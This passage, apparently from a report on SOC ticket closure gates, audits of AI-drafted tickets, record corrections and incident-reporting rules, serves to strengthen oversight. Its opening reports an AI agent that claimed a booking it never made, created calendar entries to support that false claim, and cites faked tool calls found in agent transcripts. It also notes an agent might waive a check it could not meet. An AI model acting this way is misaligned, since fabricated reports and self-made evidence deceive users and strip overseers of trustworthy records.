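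| Remaining work has an owner | Number of a separate ticket, with a name and a date | Nobody |

The second column should contain records that the agent didn't write. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test run in which an agent reported seeing a reservation page that it had never captured. It then created two calendar entries with flight times and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete. Someone who checked the calendar would have found two entries that seemed to support the agent's claim, but the agent had created both based on that claim.

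An agent's own activity log can also be unreliable if the agent can change it. Smyth and colleagues cite a review of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. METR, the organisation that conducted the review and evaluates AI systems, found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The login system provides safer proof that somebody disabled an account, and software can request that proof when the ticket is being closed.

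When someone waives a condition, its field should read "waived", not "met", and include the person's name, the reason and, for a temporary exception, the date it ends. No AI tool's account should have permission to waive conditions, because an agent that had trouble meeting one could waive it instead.

#### Separate outcomes

Many ticketing systems have a single outcome for anything that didn't turn out to be an attack, but the gate needs at least two. "No attack found" should require that the necessary searches finished, that logging was on, and that the records support a harmless explanation. "Not enough evidence" applies when a log is missing or a search keeps failing. The AI draft in Google's test that gave "no action needed" as the reason for closing did not distinguish between these outcomes.

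When the same alert fires again, three earlier tickets marked "not enough evidence", unlike three marked "no attack found", are a reason to look harder and to find out why the logs keep going missing.

Analysts need to be able to mark a ticket "not enough evidence" without penalty. If the system offers only "resolved" and "no attack found", or if a manager questions every ticket marked "not enough evidence", analysts whose logs have expired will choose whichever option closes the ticket with the least trouble.

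### The decision on VM-7

The VM-7 ticket has to stay open under the gate, even though the AI tool's summary makes the work sound finished, with the machine disabled, no data accessed and the configuration fixed.

| Condition | What the ticket holds | What remains to do |
|---|---|---|
| Attack stopped | L5: VM-7 disabled at 02:21 | Nothing, while it stays off |
| Spread known | L4: port scanning, for up to 16 minutes | Search the scanned machines for logins and new jobs |
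| Evidence safe | No record of a disk copy | Copy the disk before anyone restores it |
| No way back in | L2: new scheduled job | Remove the job and change the passwords |
| Weakness fixed | Only the summary's claim | Find the change record and run a test |
| Service normal | VM-7 is off | Restore it after the steps above |
| Searches finished | L6: timed out | Run the query again |
| Remaining work has an owner | No names or dates | Assign each task |

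The third and fourth claims in the summary are each enough to keep the ticket open. The third claim is that no data were accessed. To check it, someone has to rerun the L6 query soon, before the storage logs expire. If the query returns reads of customer files, the case becomes a data breach with legal deadlines. If logging was on and the query finishes without finding any, the ticket can state that the storage logs show no access by VM-7 or its accounts in that period.

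If the query keeps failing or logging was off, the ticket can still close, but the SOC manager would have to waive the condition. The outcome would be "attack probable, access to data unknown". Whoever decides whether to notify customers should see the word "unknown" rather than a reassuring sentence.

The team needs to test the fourth claim, that the owner has fixed the configuration. If the fix was meant to block root logins from outside addresses, the simplest test is to try such a login and see whether the machine refuses it. The team has to do this while VM-7 is running but before it returns to service, perhaps on an isolated network with one permitted test connection.

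The team has to copy the disk before removing the job or restoring the backup, because both steps change the disk. A rule like R2 could enforce this order by blocking the restore until the ticket contains the hash of a disk copy.

### What a strict gate costs

No published study seems to have measured how many wrong closures a gate prevents in a SOC, or how much time the gate takes. The time is easier to estimate. If an analyst needs 30 seconds for each of the eight conditions, a gate adds four minutes to every ticket. A SOC that closes 200 tickets a day would spend more than 13 hours a day on the gate, as much as it would spend checking every summary against the logs.

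Most tickets don't need all eight. For example, a reported phishing email that no one opened doesn't require copying a disk. A short gate for such cases could cover only whether the searches finished, which outcome applies and whether any work remains. Software can fill in the first answer from the query log. The full gate would apply to tickets involving a confirmed or probable intrusion, an administrator's account or a critical system.

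Delay can also do damage. Copying a one-terabyte disk at 150 megabytes per second takes nearly two hours, and a hospital may not be able to wait that long for a server that holds patient records. This is a good reason to let the incident lead waive the evidence condition. For a virtual machine like VM-7, saving a snapshot of the disk usually takes minutes, so there is much less reason to waive it. The team can also reduce delay by restoring the service before closing the ticket. VM-7 could return to service once the team has copied the disk, removed the job and tested the fix, while the ticket stays open for the storage query.

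Box-ticking is harder to prevent. An analyst with 30 tickets left at the end of a shift may attach any log that the form accepts, and an AI tool that fills in the form can do the same faster. Asking for more detail probably makes this worse. A field that software checks automatically, such as whether the scheduled job still exists, allows much less box-ticking than a text box labelled "eradication confirmed".

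Some departures from the rules are also reasonable. Barbieri and colleagues cite research in which analysts often departed from their written procedures in systematic ways. Local circumstances that the procedure's author didn't foresee can explain some of these departures. If the record of waivers shows that analysts waive the same condition in most tickets, the SOC should ask them why before it tightens the rule, because the condition may not fit the work.

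## Auditing closed tickets and correcting wrong records

A ticket can pass a closure gate and still be wrong, so a SOC also has to audit tickets it has already closed.

### Why the usual figures look good either way

Suppose that six months after a SOC introduces an AI tool, analysts close tickets in half the time, reopen fewer of them and overrule the tool less often. These figures could mean that the tool has improved or that analysts have stopped checking its work. Skipping checks saves time, people reopen a ticket only when they notice something wrong with it, and an analyst who doesn't open the logs rarely finds a reason to overrule the tool's draft.

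A little arithmetic shows how misleading the override rate can be. Let e be the share of drafts that contain an error, and c the share of those errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers never overrule a correct draft, then

override rate = e × c, and

closed tickets with an error = e × (1 − c).

| Situation | Drafts with an error | Errors caught | Override rate | Closed tickets with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
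| At the start | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| The tool improves | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| Reviewers check less | 10% | 40% | 4% | 6% |

The override rate halves in both of the later situations, but the share of tickets closed with an error halves in one and triples in the other. A manager can't tell which has happened from the override rate alone, but can work it out by also knowing c, the share of errors that reviewers catch. For example, if reviewers catch 40% of errors and overrule 4% of drafts, about 10% of drafts are wrong and 6% of tickets close with an error.

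### Measures that separate the two

| Measure | If the tool has improved | If people check less |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tickets in a random sample that auditors reinvestigate | Falls | Rises |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Claims with a working link to a record | Stays the same or rises | Stays the same or falls |
| Reviews in which somebody opened the logs | Stays about the same | Falls |

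Reinvestigation is the most informative of these and takes the most work. An audit of closed tickets should go back to the source records. This goes further than the proposal by Google's researchers to sample AI-written summaries for quality control. The auditor, who should not have worked on the case, gets the alert and the preserved logs without the summary or the verdict. She reaches her own conclusion before comparing it with the ticket. Software should pick the tickets at random after they close, so that nobody can take extra care with the ones that will be audited.

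Auditors won't be able to reinvestigate some tickets because the logs have expired. They should count these tickets separately, not as correct. If 40 tickets in a sample of 300 have no logs left, the audit covers only the other 260. The error rate among the 40 is unknown and may well be higher than average. Auditing every few weeks instead of once a year prevents most cases of logs expiring before the audit.

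Software can easily calculate the last two measures for every ticket, so they are useful for deciding where to look first. But neither is proof that anyone checked a claim, and it can be harmless that people open logs less often if the ticket now displays the relevant records beside each claim.

### How many tickets to check

If a share p of closed tickets is wrong and auditors reinvestigate n of them at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one wrong ticket is

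1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the AI closed 1% of alerts wrongly, a random sample of 300 closed alerts would have about a 95% chance of including at least one error. So if auditors recheck 300 of 100,000 alerts that the AI closed and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be about 1%, or 1,000 alerts. A much higher rate would probably have produced at least one error in the sample.

The upper bound for any clean sample of n tickets is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/n. The hours below assume 15 minutes per ticket, based on one university SOC analyst's estimate for a ticket without the AI assistant.

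| Tickets checked, none wrong | Upper bound on the error rate (95% confidence) | Wrong alerts possible among 100,000 | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 2,950 | 25 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 990 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 | 250 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 100 | 749 |

Bounding the error rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no errors, or nearly 19 weeks of full-time work for one person. A sample of 300 gives almost the same bound whether it comes from 10,000 closed alerts or a million, so a large SOC can audit itself with about the same amount of work as a small one.

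Most audits will find some wrong tickets. If 3 of the 300 tickets are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. A drop from 1% to 0.7% between two samples of this size is well within sampling error, so it is not good evidence that the error rate fell.

### Planted errors

The table assumes that auditors catch every wrong ticket in the sample, which is optimistic. A SOC can measure how many they catch by planting tickets with known errors.

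A SOC can test its auditors by copying a closed ticket that two people have verified line by line and changing one thing in the copy. The change might turn "access to data unknown" into "no data were accessed", or omit a scheduled job. The copy then joins the queue of tickets whose wording auditors check against the logs, and somebody outside the team keeps a list of the planted errors. Using copies keeps false statements out of the real records. A SOC can test its everyday reviewers similarly by planting errors in drafts, but then software has to restore the correct text before the ticket can close or a message can go to a customer.

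If auditors catch only 60% of wrong tickets, each check finds an error with probability 0.6p instead of p. After 300 clean checks, the upper bound on the error rate then rises from 0.99% to about 1.7% (0.99% / 0.6). Bounding the rate at 0.1% takes about 5,000 clean checks instead of 3,000.

The 60% catch rate is an estimate. If it comes from 30 catches in 50 planted errors, the true rate could be from about 45% to 74%, and at 45% the bound is 2.2%.

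The type of error planted probably matters more than the number. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of typing errors but only 31% of errors that required applying a definition. If auditors performed the same way, a SOC that planted only typing errors would calculate a bound of 1.2%, but the correct bound for the harder errors would be 3.2%. Planted errors are best modeled on mistakes that earlier audits found in the SOC's own tickets.

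The scores are more reliable for assessing the whole team or comparing review methods than for ranking individual analysts. With ten planted errors each, an analyst who normally catches 80% will catch six or fewer about one time in eight, so a ranking would largely reflect luck. Ranking would also give analysts a reason to spend their time hunting for the planted errors.

### Where to look hardest

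In a purely random sample, most of the checks fall on tickets where a mistake would do little harm. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 closed alerts involve administrators' accounts or critical systems. A random sample of 300 would include about six of them. If the checks found no errors in those six, the error rate among these high-risk alerts could still be as high as 39%.

If the auditors instead check 150 alerts from that group and 150 from the rest and find no errors, the bound is about 2% in each group. This is a much better use of the same 75 hours, although the bound for the routine alerts is looser.

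The auditors then have to weight the results by the size of each group. If they find three wrong tickets among the 150 high-risk alerts they sampled and none among the 150 others, the right estimate is 2% of the 2,000 high-risk alerts, or 40 wrong tickets. Pooling the samples would give 3 in 300, or 1% of all 100,000 tickets, and put the total at 1,000.

#### Attacks too rare to find by sampling

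Random audits work well for common problems, such as unsupported statements in summaries. They are nearly useless for measuring how many attacks an AI tool closes as harmless, because so few alerts are attacks.

Wang and colleagues cited a study in which one alert in 10,000 was a real attack. At that rate, 100,000 alerts in a SOC would contain about ten attacks. If the tool closed all ten, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them only about 3% of the time. An audit could therefore easily find no missed attacks even if the tool missed every one.

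The SOC has to supply attacks itself to measure how many the tool misses. A testing team can stage known techniques on the organisation's own systems, or replay recorded attacks through the alert queue, and count how many the tool closes. By the same formula, if the tool escalates all 60 staged attacks, its miss rate on attacks of that kind could still be about 5%. The 60 have to be separate attacks, not 60 alerts from one web scan. Staged attacks can't represent techniques that nobody on the testing team has thought of, which is a reason to keep auditing high-risk tickets as well.

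### Why to sample human-closed tickets too

Judging an AI tool that closes tickets requires comparing its error rate with that of analysts working alone. If an audit finds errors in 2% of AI-closed tickets and analysts get 4% wrong, the tool is an improvement. Few SOCs know their analysts' error rate, because they had no reason to audit their analysts before adopting AI. Auditing only the AI also makes it look worse than it is, since nobody has counted the human mistakes.

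Error rates for AI tools and analysts are comparable only if both handle similar alerts. AI tools usually close the easy alerts and pass the hard ones to people, so analysts may have a higher error rate because their work is harder. For a fairer test, a team can send analysts a random share of the same kinds of alert that the AI handles, without any AI output. The auditor shouldn't know whether the AI or an analyst closed each ticket, although the writing style may reveal this.

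Auditors need large samples to detect small differences in error rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% and 2%, they would need to check about 2,300 tickets in each group. Most SOCs can't check that many, but a few hundred from each group will reveal a large difference, which is usually enough to decide whether the tool should keep closing a type of alert by itself.

### Correcting a wrong record

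Suppose the SOC had closed the VM-7 ticket based on the AI tool's summary, before the SOC had a closure gate. Five weeks later, an auditor repeats the query behind L6. This time it finishes and shows that VM-7 read 214 customer files between 02:08 and 02:14. Replacing "no data were accessed" with the correct finding would destroy the evidence of what went wrong. A safer procedure has five steps.

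1. Reopen the ticket and give it an owner. If the system can't reopen old tickets, the team opens a new one and links the two in both directions, so that anyone who finds the old ticket also finds the correction.
2. Keep the old version, including the review entry and the records that were available then. A manager who told customers their data were safe needs to be able to show what the ticket contained on that day.
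3. Correct by addition. The wrong sentence stays visible with a mark that somebody has withdrawn it, and the new statement appears beside it with its own link and date. The new query result becomes L7, while L6 stays as it was.
4. Trace who relied on the ticket. The access log lists who opened it, but not people who received a copy or heard its conclusion in a meeting. The team also has to search emails, reports, later tickets that cite this one, and any collection of old tickets from which AI tools draw. Somebody then tells each person directly.
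5. Search for other tickets with the same fault.

The correction itself can be short.

| Field | Entry for VM-7 |
|---|---|
| Withdrawn statement | "No data were accessed" |
| New statement | VM-7 read 214 customer files between 02:08 and 02:14 |
| Basis | L7, a repeat of the query in L6 |
| Cause of the error | The AI tool treated a timed-out query as an empty result |
| Discovered by, and when | Auditor's name, date and time |
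| People who relied on it | Customer relations; the authors of two later tickets |
| Search for similar tickets | Every ticket with a failed query and a claim that nothing happened |

The last row shows where a single audit can justify the effort. A sample of 300 might turn up only one ticket like VM-7, but once the team knows the cause, software can search all 100,000 for the same combination of a failed query and a reassuring claim. Someone should reinvestigate every ticket the search finds, rather than a sample, because the search selected them for a pattern already linked to an error. The search works only if the SOC kept records of its failed queries or, where a model version or prompt caused the error, of the tool's settings.

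The "cause of the error" field should be specific, because different causes have different remedies. "The AI hallucinated" is true of many wrong summaries but doesn't help anyone prevent the next one. For VM-7, the connecting software may have returned an empty list instead of an error, and the reviewer approved the ticket without opening L6.

A correction also differs from an update, and securities law makes a similar distinction. If someone had already read the files when the team closed the ticket, the ticket was wrong from the start. If an intruder used a stolen password to read them a week later, the ticket may have been right at the time and become outdated. Later readers need to know which it was, because only a correction casts doubt on decisions people had already made.

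### Reporting deadlines and amended reports

Regulators may have relied on the ticket too. Their deadlines often fall before an investigation is over, so the rules have to allow for incomplete early reports.

#### US public companies

The SEC, the US securities regulator, adopted its current rule on reporting cybersecurity incidents in July 2023. The rule requires a company to report a material incident within four business days under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events to investors. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

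The four days start when the company decides the incident is material, rather than when it discovers it. A company that decides on a Wednesday has until the following Tuesday, barring holidays. It must decide without unreasonable delay, but a wrong ticket can unintentionally hold up the decision. If the VM-7 ticket records that no data was accessed, the people who judge materiality may never hear of the case. The US Attorney General can also delay publication for national security or public safety reasons.

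The report describes the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely impact on the company. The SEC's 2022 proposal would also have required companies to report whether anyone had stolen, altered or accessed data, and whether the company had fixed the problem. The last two claims in the VM-7 summary cover these subjects. Critics objected that publishing the state of repairs could help attackers, and the final rule doesn't require it. Companies must still report access to data when it is a material part of the incident.

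If some of the required information is not yet available, the company must say so in the report. It must then file an amendment within four business days after it determines the information or the information becomes available. A ticket that lists access to data as "unknown" therefore fits the form better than one that contains a guess.

The rule doesn't require an amendment for every new fact. However, the SEC reminds companies that they may have a duty to correct a statement that was untrue when they made it, for example if they later find contradictory information that existed at the time. The unread storage logs for VM-7 would be such information. Companies may also have a duty to update a statement that later events make materially inaccurate, though US courts disagree about this. One appeals court rejected a duty to update before the next quarterly report.

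Some companies voluntarily report an incident under Item 8.01 of the form, rather than Item 1.05, before they have judged whether it is material. Gerding (2024), in a statement as an SEC official, pointed out that they must still make that judgement without unreasonable delay. According to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), 26 of the 41 companies that had disclosed a new incident since April 2024 used Item 8.01, and 15 used Item 1.05. The law firm also found that amended reports often don't make clear when the company discovered the new information. Companies could easily supply that date if their correction entries recorded it.

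The rule may not last. In April 2026, the American Bankers Association and four other associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 (*ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). They would prefer a return to general principles for disclosing material incidents.

#### The European Union

Article 23 of the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) covers significant incidents at organisations that national laws class as essential or important, in sectors such as energy, health and digital services. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. The article's reporting schedule includes updates, as the full text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV* shows.

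| Report | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware of the significant incident | Whether the organisation suspects a malicious act or effects in other countries |
| Incident notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | Updates to the warning, a first assessment of severity and impact, and any available indicators of compromise |
| Intermediate report | When the authority asks for one | Relevant changes in status |
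| Final report | One month after the incident notification | Detailed description, likely threat or root cause, countermeasures and any effects in other countries |

If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report instead. It then sends the final report within a month of handling the incident.

These rules require less certainty than a team in a hurry might assume. ILR, a regulator in Luxembourg, advises that organisations can send the early warning before they can define the impact. Even the final report only has to give the cause that is "likely" to have triggered the incident. Under the directive, notifying an authority doesn't in itself increase an organisation's liability, which removes one reason to wait for a clearer account.

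Article 23 contains no separate procedure for correcting an error in a final report. An audit could easily find the error after the report has gone out, as in the VM-7 example, where the audit came five weeks after the incident. The sensible course is to check what national law requires and then send the authority a dated correction. For this, the team needs a copy of each report and a note of which version of the ticket the report was based on.

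The EU may also change where organisations send their reports. The Council, which represents member states' governments, favours a single national entry point for incidents that fall under several EU laws, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. This is a negotiating position, not yet law.

#### Large AI developers

Developers of the most capable AI models must separately report critical safety incidents within 15 days under California's SB 53 and, from 1 January 2027, within 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
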